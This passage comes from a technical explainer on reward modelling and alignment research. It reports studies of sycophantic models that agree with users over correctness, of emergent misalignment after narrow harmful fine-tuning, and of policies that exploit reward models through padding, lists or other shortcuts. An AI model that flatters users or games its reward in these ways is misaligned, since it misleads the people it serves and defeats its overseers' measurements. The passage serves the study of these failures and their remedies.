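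Larger students copied their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller students did. This is encouraging, but it may hold only when the supervisor is a small language model. Language models learn mainly from human writing, so they may imitate people's mistakes much more easily than another model's. Burns and colleagues warn that this could make their results too optimistic. They also measured only the reward models' accuracy and did not train a policy against them.

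In reward modelling, first training the students to predict the text of the responses, without showing them which ones people preferred, raised recovery by about 10 to 20 percentage points. Also stopping training at the best point raised it to 30–40%, but finding that point required the correct labels. The improvement from extra text supports the idea that a concept is easier to draw out when the model already represents it strongly, although some responses came from people or stronger models and may have carried extra information.

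### Telling the model who is judging

Harris and colleagues accept that simplicity bias can correct some mistakes in feedback, but expect systematic ones to survive. Their method, evaluation-conditioned training, adds a description of the evaluator to each training prompt. At deployment, the developer describes a better evaluator than any in the training data. They hope the model will attribute the pattern of mistakes to the evaluator instead of learning it as part of what makes a response good.

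In the first experiment, Harris and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 6,300 examples of deliberately biased political writing, each from one of four perspectives ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. They trained one version with the correct perspective in each prompt, another with a random one, and a third with none. At deployment, the prompt described an unbiased evaluator, which had never appeared in training.

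The version with correct descriptions was even-handed on 64.8% of 1,350 new pairs of prompts, compared with 49.4% for random descriptions and 49.8% for none. The original model scored 82.0% before this training, so correct descriptions prevented a little under half of the drop caused by the biased data. The version trained with them also refused less often than the original model. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the responses and a closely related model had written the training data, so the researchers treat the result as only indicative.

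The second experiment used reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. Rejecting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1, and accepting it earned s, which varied from 0.5 to 1.5. The prompt gave the evaluator's suggestibility as a percentage, which ranged from 33% at s = 0.5 to 100% at s = 1.5 during training and was 0% at deployment.

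| Training condition | False-positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No description | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Random description | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct description | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The false-positive rate appears to be a share of all answers, including the half given to problems the user had got right. If so, a model that always agreed with the user would score about 50%, so the first two versions were almost completely sycophantic. The third version's averages combine six training runs that learned to follow the description with three that stayed sycophantic.

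The test was also easier than it may seem, because rejecting a wrong answer already earned more than accepting it whenever s was below 1, so about half of the training prompts rewarded honesty. Without the description, accepting and rejecting a wrong answer earned the same on average, so there was little training pressure on the model to change. The experiment shows that a model can extend honest behaviour from suggestibility levels where honesty was rewarded to lower levels it has not seen, but not that a model can become honest when every evaluator in training rewards the same mistake.

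Harris and colleagues discuss two objections. The first is that developers may describe their evaluators inaccurately. They reply that describing the flaws in feedback is easier than giving flawless feedback. The second is that a model may ignore a description of an evaluator that it does not believe exists, and they are less certain about this one. Their experiments trained policies directly, so it is unclear whether describing the annotators would help a reward model in the same way.

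### Why narrow training can have broad effects

Systematic mistakes often affect only some topics. For example, annotators may reward bad medical advice because they can't check it, but judge everyday advice well. A reward model could learn "prefer bad advice, but only about medicine" or a broader rule. The best evidence on which rule training favours comes from studies of policies.

Fine-tuning a language model on harmful examples from one narrow domain, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated ones. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) note that experts failed to predict it in a survey registered before the result was known. They tried to explain it by the kinds of solution that training tends to produce.

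In preliminary results from this project, a model trained on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions. To produce a model that misbehaved only on medical questions, the researchers added a KL penalty for changing its behaviour in other domains. This model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. A narrow solution therefore exists, but training without the penalty did not produce it.

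The researchers then compared the narrow and general solutions in three ways:

- **Efficiency.** They scaled the weights added by fine-tuning up and down and measured the loss on the medical training data. The general solution reached a lower loss, typically with a smaller weight norm.
- **Stability.** They added noise to those weights. The loss of the narrow solution rose faster.
- **Persistence.** They removed the KL penalty from the narrow model and continued training. The model went back to the general solution.

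The general solution is therefore simpler by two of the measures described earlier, weight norm and stability under noise. It also takes fewer words to describe ("give bad advice" rather than "give bad advice if the question is medical"). Soligo and colleagues also report that general misalignment has more influence on the model's predictions of pretraining text, which fits the idea that pretraining makes some concepts easy to use.

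More surprisingly, the general solution also fits the medical data better, possibly because the narrow model has to classify each question as medical or not. Suppose the general model gives a harmful answer from the training data a probability of 0.90. If the narrow model assigns only a 95% probability to the question being medical, it might give the same answer a probability of about 0.855. Its loss is then 0.157 instead of 0.105, even though it has learned the same bad advice. The researchers proposed this explanation as a hypothesis, and it still needs direct testing.

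Later work disputes how broadly the general solution applies. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured how far each test prompt was from the harmful training data in the original model's internal representation. Models gave less harmful responses to prompts further away, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the content the same also reduced the rate of misaligned responses, by 52.5% on average.

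Li and colleagues also challenge the claim by Soligo and colleagues that models trained on different harmful datasets arrive at the same internal representation of misalignment. For each dataset, they computed a direction in the trained model's internal activity that separates misaligned responses from ordinary ones. In an Olmo model, the directions from medical and financial advice were similar (cosine similarity 0.77), but those from medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated (−0.04). Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its rate of misaligned responses from 4.48% to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28%.

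*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) warns about surface features. Differences in response length explained most of an effect in which a few good examples seemed to reverse emergent misalignment almost immediately.

These results suggest that harmful training has its broadest effects on inputs that the model represents as similar to the training data. Li and colleagues did not repeat the comparison of efficiency and stability, so their results do not overturn it. A rule that is not restricted to medical inputs could still be more efficient than one that is, even if its effects weaken on inputs less similar to the training data.

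### What this suggests for rewards

The experiments on emergent misalignment concern policies, not reward models. Both usually start from similar pretrained networks and learn by gradient descent, so a mistake limited to one topic could also be harder for a reward model to learn than a broader one. If annotators reward overconfidence only on medical questions, the reward model might then learn to reward it on nearby topics such as nutrition or fitness.

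There are also reasons to expect reward models to behave differently from these policies. The policies learned to make particular harmful responses more likely, while a reward model learns from the difference between two responses to the same prompt. Razin and colleagues compared explicit and implicit reward models and found that even changing how a network produces its score can alter which inputs it gets right. Preference datasets also usually cover many topics, so correct labels on the other topics count against a broad rule.

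However, correct examples from other topics may not be enough. In the preliminary work on medical advice, the researchers mixed the bad advice with good advice from other domains. The model still became broadly misaligned when bad advice made up only a sixth of the data, and below that share it learned neither the narrow nor the general behaviour well. If reward models behave similarly, accurate labels on everyday questions would not reliably stop annotators' mistakes on medical questions from affecting other topics.

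## Whether a simplicity prior can recover preferences from behaviour

Correcting for people's mistakes requires knowing which of their choices are mistakes. Someone who orders coffee late at night may want it, or may be giving in to a craving they will regret. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour would not reveal both what they want and how they fall short of getting it. More data would not solve this, they argue, because the problem remains even for an observer who already knows what the person would do in every situation.

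Their argument is about inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from behaviour. An annotator's comparisons are a narrow kind of behaviour, so the argument is also relevant to reward models, though less directly.

### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person with two functions. The reward R represents what the person wants, and gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1. The planner p takes a reward and returns a policy, which here means the person's own rule for choosing actions. The planner covers everything about how they pursue what they want, including their biases and lapses. A decomposition of an observed policy π is any pair (p, R) such that

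p(R) = π

The observer sees only the policy π. Without some restriction on the planner, π is compatible with every reward, because one possible planner returns π whatever reward it is given.

This is worse than the ambiguity between equivalent rewards described earlier. Watching a perfectly rational agent in many different environments can resolve much of that ambiguity. If the agent is irrational, more environments need not help, because the planner that ignores its input can reproduce the agent's behaviour there too.

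Now suppose a machine has to act for the person without knowing R. Its regret, Reg(π, R), is the gap between the best total reward available under R and the total that its own policy π earns. Armstrong and Mindermann take a bound on this regret from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). Whatever policy π the machine follows,

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × [max over R and π′ of Reg(π′, R)]

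The proof compares a reward R with its negative. Let M and m be the highest and lowest possible totals under R, and let v be the machine's total under R. The machine's regret is M − v if the true reward is R, and v − m if it is −R. These regrets add up to M − m, so at least one is at least (M − m)/2. Choosing the R with the largest M − m gives the bound.

If the right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one −1, a machine that always serves coffee has a worst-case regret of 2. A machine that flips a coin has an expected regret of 1, and no policy has a lower worst-case expected regret. The bound is correct, but it isn't very informative about people, because it allows any conceivable reward to be the true one.

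### Why the simplest decompositions are the wrong ones

Researchers call results like this no-free-lunch theorems, and the standard way around them is to assume that simpler hypotheses are more probable. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to argue that this assumption doesn't work here. They measure the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by the joint Kolmogorov complexity of the planner and the reward.

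Any compatible pair generates π when the planner is applied to the reward. That step takes very little code, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than π itself. Three degenerate pairs come close to this limit:

- The indifferent planner returns π whatever the reward is, and the reward is zero everywhere.
- The greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The reward, R_π, is 1 for the action that π takes in each state and 0 for every other action.
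- The anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −R_π.

Each of these is a program for π with a short addition. The first adds a function that always returns zero. The second adds a line that checks whether an action matches π and a loop that finds the largest value. The third adds the same code as the second, plus a couple of minus signs.

The correct decomposition also has a counterpart of almost the same length in which the person wants the exact opposite. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that flips the sign of its reward and then does what p would do. Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, so if (p, R) is the correct decomposition, (−p, −R) produces the same behaviour.

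Suppose someone always picks coffee over tea, morning and night. They enjoy it in the morning, but at night it keeps them awake, and on reflection they would rather have had tea. All five explanations below fit this behaviour, and the last column shows what a machine would serve if it maximised the reward in each.

| Planner | Reward in the morning | Reward at night | Machine serves |
|---|---|---|---|
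| Chooses well in the morning, gives in to a craving at night | coffee 1, tea 0 | coffee 0, tea 1 | coffee, then tea |
| Indifferent | both 0 | both 0 | anything |
| Greedy | coffee 1, tea 0 | coffee 1, tea 0 | coffee both times |
| Anti-greedy | coffee −1, tea 0 | coffee −1, tea 0 | tea both times |
| The first planner, negated | coffee −1, tea 0 | coffee 0, tea −1 | tea, then coffee |

If the first row is right, a machine that relies on the last row serves the wrong drink every time. The first row is longer than the greedy one because the night must appear in it twice, once in the reward and once in the planner, and the two cancel out in the behaviour. Observing the person's choices can't make up for the extra length, because all five rows predict the same choices.

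Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that, because Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, someone could design a language in which the correct pair is the single character 0. They therefore restrict the result to reasonable languages, in which operations such as negating a function or applying a planner to a reward add at most c bits, for some intuitively small c. In NeurIPS's published reviews of the paper (2018), a reviewer of an earlier draft objected that the draft set no limit on c. The number of pairs that count among the simplest grows exponentially with c, so the result means little if c is large. That seems a fair criticism of the formal statement, although the operations take only a few lines of code in any ordinary language.

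Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help. A penalty on running time doesn't rule out the indifferent pair, which runs about as fast as π. A greedy planner would normally have to run π once for each available action, but if it can read the reward's source code, it can recognise the special form of R_π and run π just once. Limiting only the reward's complexity favours the zero reward, and limiting only the planner's favours the greedy planner. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but it still allows mixtures that use the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in others.

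### Is the reasonable decomposition more complex?

So far the argument shows that some bad decompositions are close to the simplest possible. To conclude that a simplicity prior would select a bad one, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the reasonable decomposition to be more complex than these. They conjecture that it is, with mostly qualitative support.

Part of that support comes from how detailed human irrationality is. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much those people would pay for goods. A full decomposition has to specify how strong this effect is for each person and product, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs need none of this detail, because the person never makes a mistake under the indifferent and greedy pairs, and every action is a mistake of the same size under the anti-greedy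 pair.

They also argue that behaviour alone doesn't determine these details. American and Indian participants in one study explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People disagree about which choices in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, are rational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Choosing one decomposition therefore seems to require information that π doesn't contain. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour without finding one.

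### The comparison with physics

Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the same reasoning would prevent anyone from inferring the laws of physics, yet few people conclude that Occam's razor is useless in physics. Let E be the whole history of the universe, and let the laws L turn the initial conditions C into that history, so that L(C) = E. There are degenerate pairs here too. C could be empty while L lists everything in E, or C could be E while L does nothing. Both pairs are only slightly longer than the shortest program for E. The true laws are also complicated, they contain information that E lacks (such as what would have happened under other conditions), and physicists have not finished finding them.

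Kokotajlo argues that something can be very complex and still be part of the shortest program for something else. The degenerate pairs all contain a program for π, and the shortest such program may work by applying the person's real planner to their real reward. If so, the correct pair is the simplest one, and each degenerate pair is the correct pair with something added. The construction of the degenerate pairs doesn't rule this out, and neither does the complexity of human biases, because human behaviour is complex too.

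In the discussion that followed, Armstrong defended the conjecture by arguing that a reasonable decomposition generates both the policy and a complicated account of where the person goes wrong. If no short program can derive that account from the policy, any program that produces both must be longer than a program for the policy alone. Kokotajlo answered that Armstrong was assuming the point in dispute, because if the shortest program for the policy already contains the real planner and reward, producing the account of the person's mistakes adds very little code. Armstrong accepted that this was possible, but thought somebody would probably have found a simple derivation by now if there were one.

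Centuries of failure by philosophers are weak evidence against a short derivation, because they are evidence only about methods that people can use. A derivation can be short to write down but impossible to carry out. For example, one could run every program of the right length in parallel until one outputs the policy, then look inside that program. For a policy of a million bits, these instructions need only about 20 bits beyond the general procedure, to specify the length.

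The physics comparison has its own problems. Prediction doesn't require separating the laws from the initial conditions correctly, since any pair that generates E predicts E. But *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* describes decomposing a person's behaviour for a different purpose, to find preferences that someone else could then satisfy. A machine that maximises the reward found this way depends entirely on the decomposition being correct.

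Kokotajlo replied that physicists also need the correct split between laws and initial conditions, to answer questions about what would have happened otherwise, such as what would have followed if a government had posted its nuclear launch codes online. If the laws are a list of events and the initial conditions are empty, changing the conditions changes nothing, and the answer is just the actual history. But physicists have evidence about the split that an observer of human behaviour lacks, because the same laws apply to a huge number of different situations and experiments can create new ones. The observer sees one planner applied to one reward, and nobody can give a person different values and watch what the same planner does with them.

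People may also lack anything like a planner and a reward. If the brain produces behaviour through many interacting parts, none of which is a reward that the others maximise, the shortest program for the policy probably won't divide into those two parts. Kokotajlo expects better theories of the mind to have many components, and expects philosophical arguments about which of them an AI system should respect and which it should improve on. He doubts that Occam's razor is sufficient to recover preferences, and claims only that Armstrong and Mindermann have not shown it to be insufficient.

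On balance, he seems right about what they have proved. If the real pair is the simplest, the prior favours it, though the degenerate pairs are close behind. If each extra bit halves a pair's prior probability, a negated pair that needs ten more bits is about a thousand times less probable. This helps only if a search can measure complexity to within ten bits, and no algorithm can compute complexity exactly. If the real pair isn't the simplest, which looks more likely given how brains work, the prior favours a different pair, and even perfect knowledge of behaviour won't correct that.

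### Normative assumptions

People often agree when they judge each other's motives and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as approximately rational. They call these normative assumptions and argue that nobody can derive them from observed behaviour alone, much as David Hume argued that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is.

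Asking people what they want does not solve the problem, because speaking is behaviour too. If the coffee drinker says they wish they had chosen tea, the greedy pair accounts for this by giving a reward for saying that sentence. Treating the sentence as evidence of a mistake requires an assumption, for example that people's calm reflections are usually more accurate about their wants than their late-night choices. This assumption is plausible and short, and the argument allows that assumptions of this kind could resolve most of the ambiguity about preferences.

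Inspecting a person's internal reasoning can also help identify their preferences. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think her cards are better, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have concluded from his confident manner that he has the one hand that beats hers. She calls in both cases, but she estimates her chance of winning from the cards in the first and from Bob's behaviour in the second. Someone who could inspect that calculation could tell the two cases apart, provided they had correctly identified which part of it represented her chance of winning.

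Pretraining may make the right assumptions easy to specify, as it does for other human concepts. Armstrong has suggested that an AI system that already understands human concepts might need only an instruction to treat a body of psychology research as roughly true. That instruction would still be a normative assumption that the developer would have to supply.

### How reward models avoid the problem

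Reward-model training uses the Bradley–Terry model, which fixes the planner in advance instead of searching over planners. It assumes that people are noisily rational, meaning they usually choose the option with the higher reward and make more errors when the rewards are close. As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out, both IRL and RLHF assume that human behaviour approximately maximises a numerical reward. Fixing the planner rules out the degenerate pairs and the negated pair, and the choice probabilities then determine the rewards up to a term that depends only on the prompt.

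The drawback is that the Bradley–Terry model treats every systematic error as a preference. If the coffee drinker chooses coffee over tea on 95 nights out of 100, the model sets coffee's night-time reward above tea's by log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. If they choose coffee every night, training pushes the difference up without limit. The model can attribute only the occasional cup of tea to error, although in this case the coffee is the mistake.

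Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider annotators whose judgement depends on their state, such as sustained stress. The reward model fits choice probabilities averaged across states, so a lasting shift in one direction acts like the systematic mistakes described earlier, even if the annotators never influence one another. Suppose rested annotators prefer response A to response B with probability 0.73, strained annotators do so with probability 0.27, and strained annotators supply 70% of the labels. A then wins about 41% of comparisons, and the fitted reward puts it 0.37 below B. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present the effect as a hypothesis to test and don't claim to have found it in real preference data.

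Other formulas besides noisy rationality have this problem. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse a wider family of models in which annotators are more likely to prefer a response the more its reward exceeds the alternative's. They show how annotators' bias towards responses that agree with the user can produce a learned reward that favours agreement over correctness.

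A more realistic planner should reduce such errors, but it is hard to know how realistic the planner has to be. Skalse and Abate (2024) argue in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no usable model of human behaviour will be completely accurate, so it matters whether a small error in the planner causes a small or a large error in the reward. They cite experiments in which the wrong planner led to large errors that shrank as the planner improved.

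Even the right planner may not be enough to recover a person's preferences. People often discount the future hyperbolically, which can make a reward look much more attractive when it is about to arrive. The late-night coffee could be an example. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) shows that the behaviour of such agents generally doesn't contain enough information to identify the policy that would be best for them.

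The planner an observer assumes also affects what they can learn. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider a person who is still finding out what they like. If the observer assumes only that the person's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks to zero, copying the person's latest choice is a good way to find the best action, but no method can guarantee recovering the sizes of the rewards. For example, someone who has settled on coffee may never reveal whether they like it slightly more than tea or vastly more. If the observer instead assumes that the person's choices settle into noisily rational ones with a known amount of noise, they can recover the sizes from how often the person makes each choice, once they fix the overall level of the rewards.

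Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies most directly when a developer stops assuming a fixed planner and tries to learn annotators' biases and preferences from the same comparisons. In the earlier example of made-up citations, describing the exception took 200 bits. It takes about as many bits to specify that annotators are fooled by made-up citations, an exception in the planner, as to specify that they like them, an exception in the reward. Both explanations predict the same labels. A simplicity prior gives no good reason to prefer the first, so the developer has to specify which explanation is right. They might have experts check some of the citations and treat the experts' verdicts as correct, or describe the annotators' weaknesses to the model, as Harris and colleagues did with their evaluators.

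## How reward models score inputs far from their training data

A reward model has to score responses unlike any that people compared to produce its training data. These scores depend on how the network extrapolates from patterns in the comparisons, and different networks extrapolate differently.

### Scores that keep rising

A linear reward multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the results, so increasing a feature with a positive weight always raises the score, without limit. The two-feature example earlier produced weights of 0.1 on quality and 0.3 on length. The training pairs differed by only 3 units in length and 1 in quality, but under this reward, 100 extra units of length add 30 points, enough to offset a 300-unit drop in quality.

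ReLU networks also become linear far from the data. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive, and zero otherwise. Suppose the network's input is t × v, where v is a fixed direction and t grows. A first-layer unit with weights a and bias b then receives t(a · v) + b. Once t is large enough, the sign of this value stops changing, so the unit's output is either zero or linear in t. A weighted sum of such units is therefore also linear in t.

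This argument shows only that the output eventually becomes linear. Xu, Zhang and colleagues found in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) that this happens almost as soon as the input leaves the training range. They trained ReLU networks on curved functions, and straight lines fitted to the predictions beyond the data always had an R² above 0.99. They also proved that in a two-layer network the slope gets within ε of its final value at a distance proportional to 1/ε. The proof assumes a squared loss and an infinitely wide network trained in infinitesimal steps, but the experiments covered ordinary networks of various depths and widths.

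Straight-line extrapolation is correct if the target is linear and the training data are varied enough. Xu and colleagues proved that two-layer ReLU networks learn a linear target everywhere as the number of examples grows, provided the training distribution covers every direction from the origin. Spurious correlations break this condition because some combinations of features never appear. In preference data, the missing combinations might be short accurate answers and long inaccurate ones.

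These results apply only loosely to reward models built from language models. Lengthening a reply adds tokens rather than multiplying the input by a constant. Most current language models also rescale the final representation to a roughly fixed size before the last linear layer, which caps the score, though the cap may be far above the score of any good answer.

### Scores that drift towards a constant

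Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that the outputs of networks with high-dimensional inputs, such as images and text, moved towards a constant as the inputs became less like the training data. This constant, which they call the optimal constant solution, is the single output that would minimise the training loss if the network ignored its input. The pattern held for eight datasets, three loss functions, and both convolutional networks and transformers, although only one of the datasets was text.

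Their explanation is that training aligns each layer's weights with the representations of training inputs. An unfamiliar input overlaps less with those weights, so its signal shrinks as it passes through the layers. The output then comes mostly from the network's bias terms, which are constants. In these experiments, the biases alone produced an output close to the optimal constant.

In one experiment, a network predicted the reward for assigning an image to each of ten classes and for abstaining. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so the average reward for naming any particular class was 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. As the researchers added noise to the images, the predictions moved towards −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining. The agent therefore abstained more often, even though nobody had trained it to detect unfamiliar images.

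Reward models trained on comparisons may not get this benefit. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on score differences, so it doesn't determine whether scores for unfamiliar responses drift high or low. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) adds a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which makes zero the best constant score.

Kang and colleagues also report two exceptions. When they altered images of digits to fool a classifier, its outputs moved further from the constant, possibly because the alterations aligned the representations more closely with the weights. A network that estimated people's ages from photographs also gave higher estimates as one type of noise increased. The researchers suspect it had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. Both exceptions are worrying for reward models, because a policy searches for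 inputs that raise the score, and a shortcut may keep working far from the training data.

Recent tests on reward models don't clearly fit either pattern. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) reports that as one kind of nonsense text got longer, its scores eventually jumped above those of good answers rather than rising steadily. In *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), the accuracy of standard reward models on long answers barely depended on the length of the answers they had trained on. This is more reassuring, but accuracy here measures how well the models rank answers, and a model can rank long answers well while scoring all of them too high.

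### Three ways to score a very long answer

Suppose people compare answers of 100 to 300 tokens, with every length equally common, and tend to prefer the longer one. Three reward functions score an answer of n tokens as n/100 within this range, so they are equally accurate on any held-out pair from the same source. Beyond 300 tokens, one keeps rising, one stays at 3, and one falls back towards 2, the average score in the training data. The table shows how they score an answer of 3,000 tokens. As before, each character of code counts as 8 bits.

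| Beyond 300 tokens | Code | Description length | Score at 3,000 tokens | Chance of beating a 300-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps rising | n/100 | 40 bits | 30 | almost 100% |
| Levels off | min(n,300)/100 | 112 bits | 3 | 50% |
| Returns to the average | n/100 if n<=300 else 2+exp(1-n/300) | 280 bits | 2 | 27% |

A policy will exploit the reward that keeps rising. Suppose a 3,000-token answer starts out a million times less likely than a 300-token one, and the KL penalty has β = 1. The earlier formula for the optimal policy makes the long answer about 530,000 times more likely than the short one under the rising reward. The long answer remains a million times less likely under the reward that levels off, and becomes slightly less likely than that under the reward that returns to the average.

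The rising reward also has the shortest description. If each extra bit halves the prior probability, a simplicity prior makes it 2⁷² times as probable as the reward that levels off, and comparisons of answers under 300 tokens can't change that ratio. Yet it is the most dangerous of the three. If the extra 2,700 tokens are padding and the answer is worth 0, the rising reward overrates it by 30 points and the others overrate it by at most 3. The rising reward's error also keeps growing as the answer gets longer.

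However, returning to the average may be the easiest continuation to learn for a network whose output drifts towards a constant, even though that continuation has the longest formula.

### When extrapolation is useful

Sometimes a developer wants the reward to keep rising beyond the range of the training data. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduces T-REX, a method meant to let agents outperform the people or programs they learn from. Inverse reinforcement learning normally looks for a reward that makes the demonstrator seem close to optimal, so an agent trained on that reward rarely does much better than the demonstrator. T-REX instead learns a reward that explains how several imperfect demonstrations are ranked. If the better demonstrations contain more of some behaviour, the agent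 can do more of it than any of them shows.

T-REX trains a reward model that scores each moment of a demonstration. It takes short clips from two demonstrations, adds up the scores in each clip, and applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the totals, treating the clip from the higher-ranked demonstration as the preferred one. A reinforcement learning agent is then trained to maximise the learned reward.

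Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games, with 12 demonstrations per game from partly trained agents. It beat the best demonstration in seven. It scored 221 in Breakout, where the best demonstration scored 32, and 587 in Enduro, where the best scored 84. In Hero it scored 0, while the best demonstration scored 13,235.

Agents sometimes scored highly even when the learned reward extrapolated poorly. For play better than the demonstrations, predicted and true scores matched closely in five games. In Q\*bert they matched poorly, but the agent still scored 32,346 against 800 because it found a repeatable way to lure an enemy off the edge. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games that neither side clearly won, a shortcut much like scoring answers by their length.

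T-REX assumes that its ranking of demonstrations is roughly right. In a simulated hopping task, it still worked well with up to about 15% of pairs ranked wrongly. Crowdworkers' rankings of the Atari demonstrations were only 63% to 88% accurate, yet T-REX outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

T-REX also assumes that whatever separates good demonstrations from bad ones will separate excellent behaviour from good behaviour. This is reasonable for a simulated robot that should run as fast as possible, since faster is better at any speed and physics limits how fast it can go. In two of three such tasks, T-REX beat the best demonstration at every level of demonstration quality tested. But a developer can't tell from rankings alone that a preference for faster runs should be extrapolated and a preference for longer answers should not.

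### Acting on several rewards at once

If the data don't settle how a reward should continue, a developer can keep several rewards that fit and be cautious where they disagree. The usual way to do this is to train an ensemble, a group of reward models that differ in their random starting points or in the order of their data. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores r₁, …, r_k:

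- the average of the scores
- the lowest score
- the average minus λ times the variance of the scores

The table applies each of these to the three rewards from the length example, with λ = 0.5.

| Combined score | 300-token answer | 3,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 3 | 11.7 |
| Lowest | 3 | 2 |
| Average minus 0.5 × variance | 3 | −72.4 |

The long answer still has the higher average score because one large error outweighs two sensible scores. The short answer ranks higher under either the lowest score or the variance penalty.

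Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges, so they could measure the intended reward exactly. They trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models on its labels and used them to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers. The ensembles improved the final result by about 30% over a single reward model, or by about 75% when a quarter of the labels were flipped. With flipped labels, averaging the five scores still led to overoptimisation, but the two more cautious ways of combining them did not.

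In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent it. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

Taking the lowest score in an ensemble works only if the members score on a common scale. Suppose one member scores two answers to the same prompt at 15 and 14, and another scores them at −3 and −1. The second member gives the lower score to both answers, so the first has no influence. The Bradley–Terry loss allows such offsets, and Eisenstein and colleagues added their penalty to remove them.

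### Why ensemble members can be wrong together

The three rewards in the length example were deliberately different. Suppose instead that all five members of an ensemble extrapolate linearly, with slopes between 0.009 and 0.011 points per token. Their scores range from 2.7 to 3.3 for a 300-token answer and from 27 to 33 for a 3,000-token answer. Using the lowest score still favours the long answer, by 27 points to 2.7. Applying the variance penalty also favours it, leaving it with about 27.8 points if the slopes are evenly spaced. The members agree because they share a simplicity bias, and their agreement makes the score look reliable.

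More generally, each ensemble member's error has a part that all members share and a part of its own. If the individual parts are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1, averaging five members reduces that to about 0.45. A shared error of 2 points stays at 2 however many members there are. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the same point about panels of AI judges, where averaging the scores cancels out the part of the error on which the judges disagree but not the part they share.

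For each task and model size, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models from scratch and fine-tuned each one five times, producing 25 reward models. Accuracy on held-out data varied little, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But in the summarisation and chat tasks, two reward models from different pretraining runs ranked different answers first out of 16 more than half the time.

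Ensembles of reward models from different pretraining runs worked best. In one summarisation test, summaries selected with them beat the starting model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles whose members shared a pretraining run and 85.3% for single reward models. A larger reward model trained on the same data judged the summaries, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors.

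Even the more varied ensembles failed when every member rewarded the same cue. About 8% of the replies in the chat data were lists, compared with about half of the policy's replies after reinforcement learning against an ensemble. In the summarisation task, the average length doubled. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but that a policy can move far from that boundary, to places where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

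Other work also suggests that random seeds alone add little variety. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) used four reward models that differed only in their seeds. Policies trained with the variance penalty wrote answers close to the maximum length, as did policies trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Policies trained on the lowest of the four scores wrote shorter answers. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that three final layers on one shared network did about as well as three separate reward models. Sharing a network lets an ensemble use less compute, but the result may also mean that the separate models weren't very different.

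Disagreement within an ensemble of reward models is not a reliable measure of distance from the training data either. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) compared policies trained with increasingly strong penalties for moving away from a reference model. As the penalty grew, the policies' answers moved closer to the reward model's training data, but the ensemble's uncertainty increased.

### Training hypotheses to disagree

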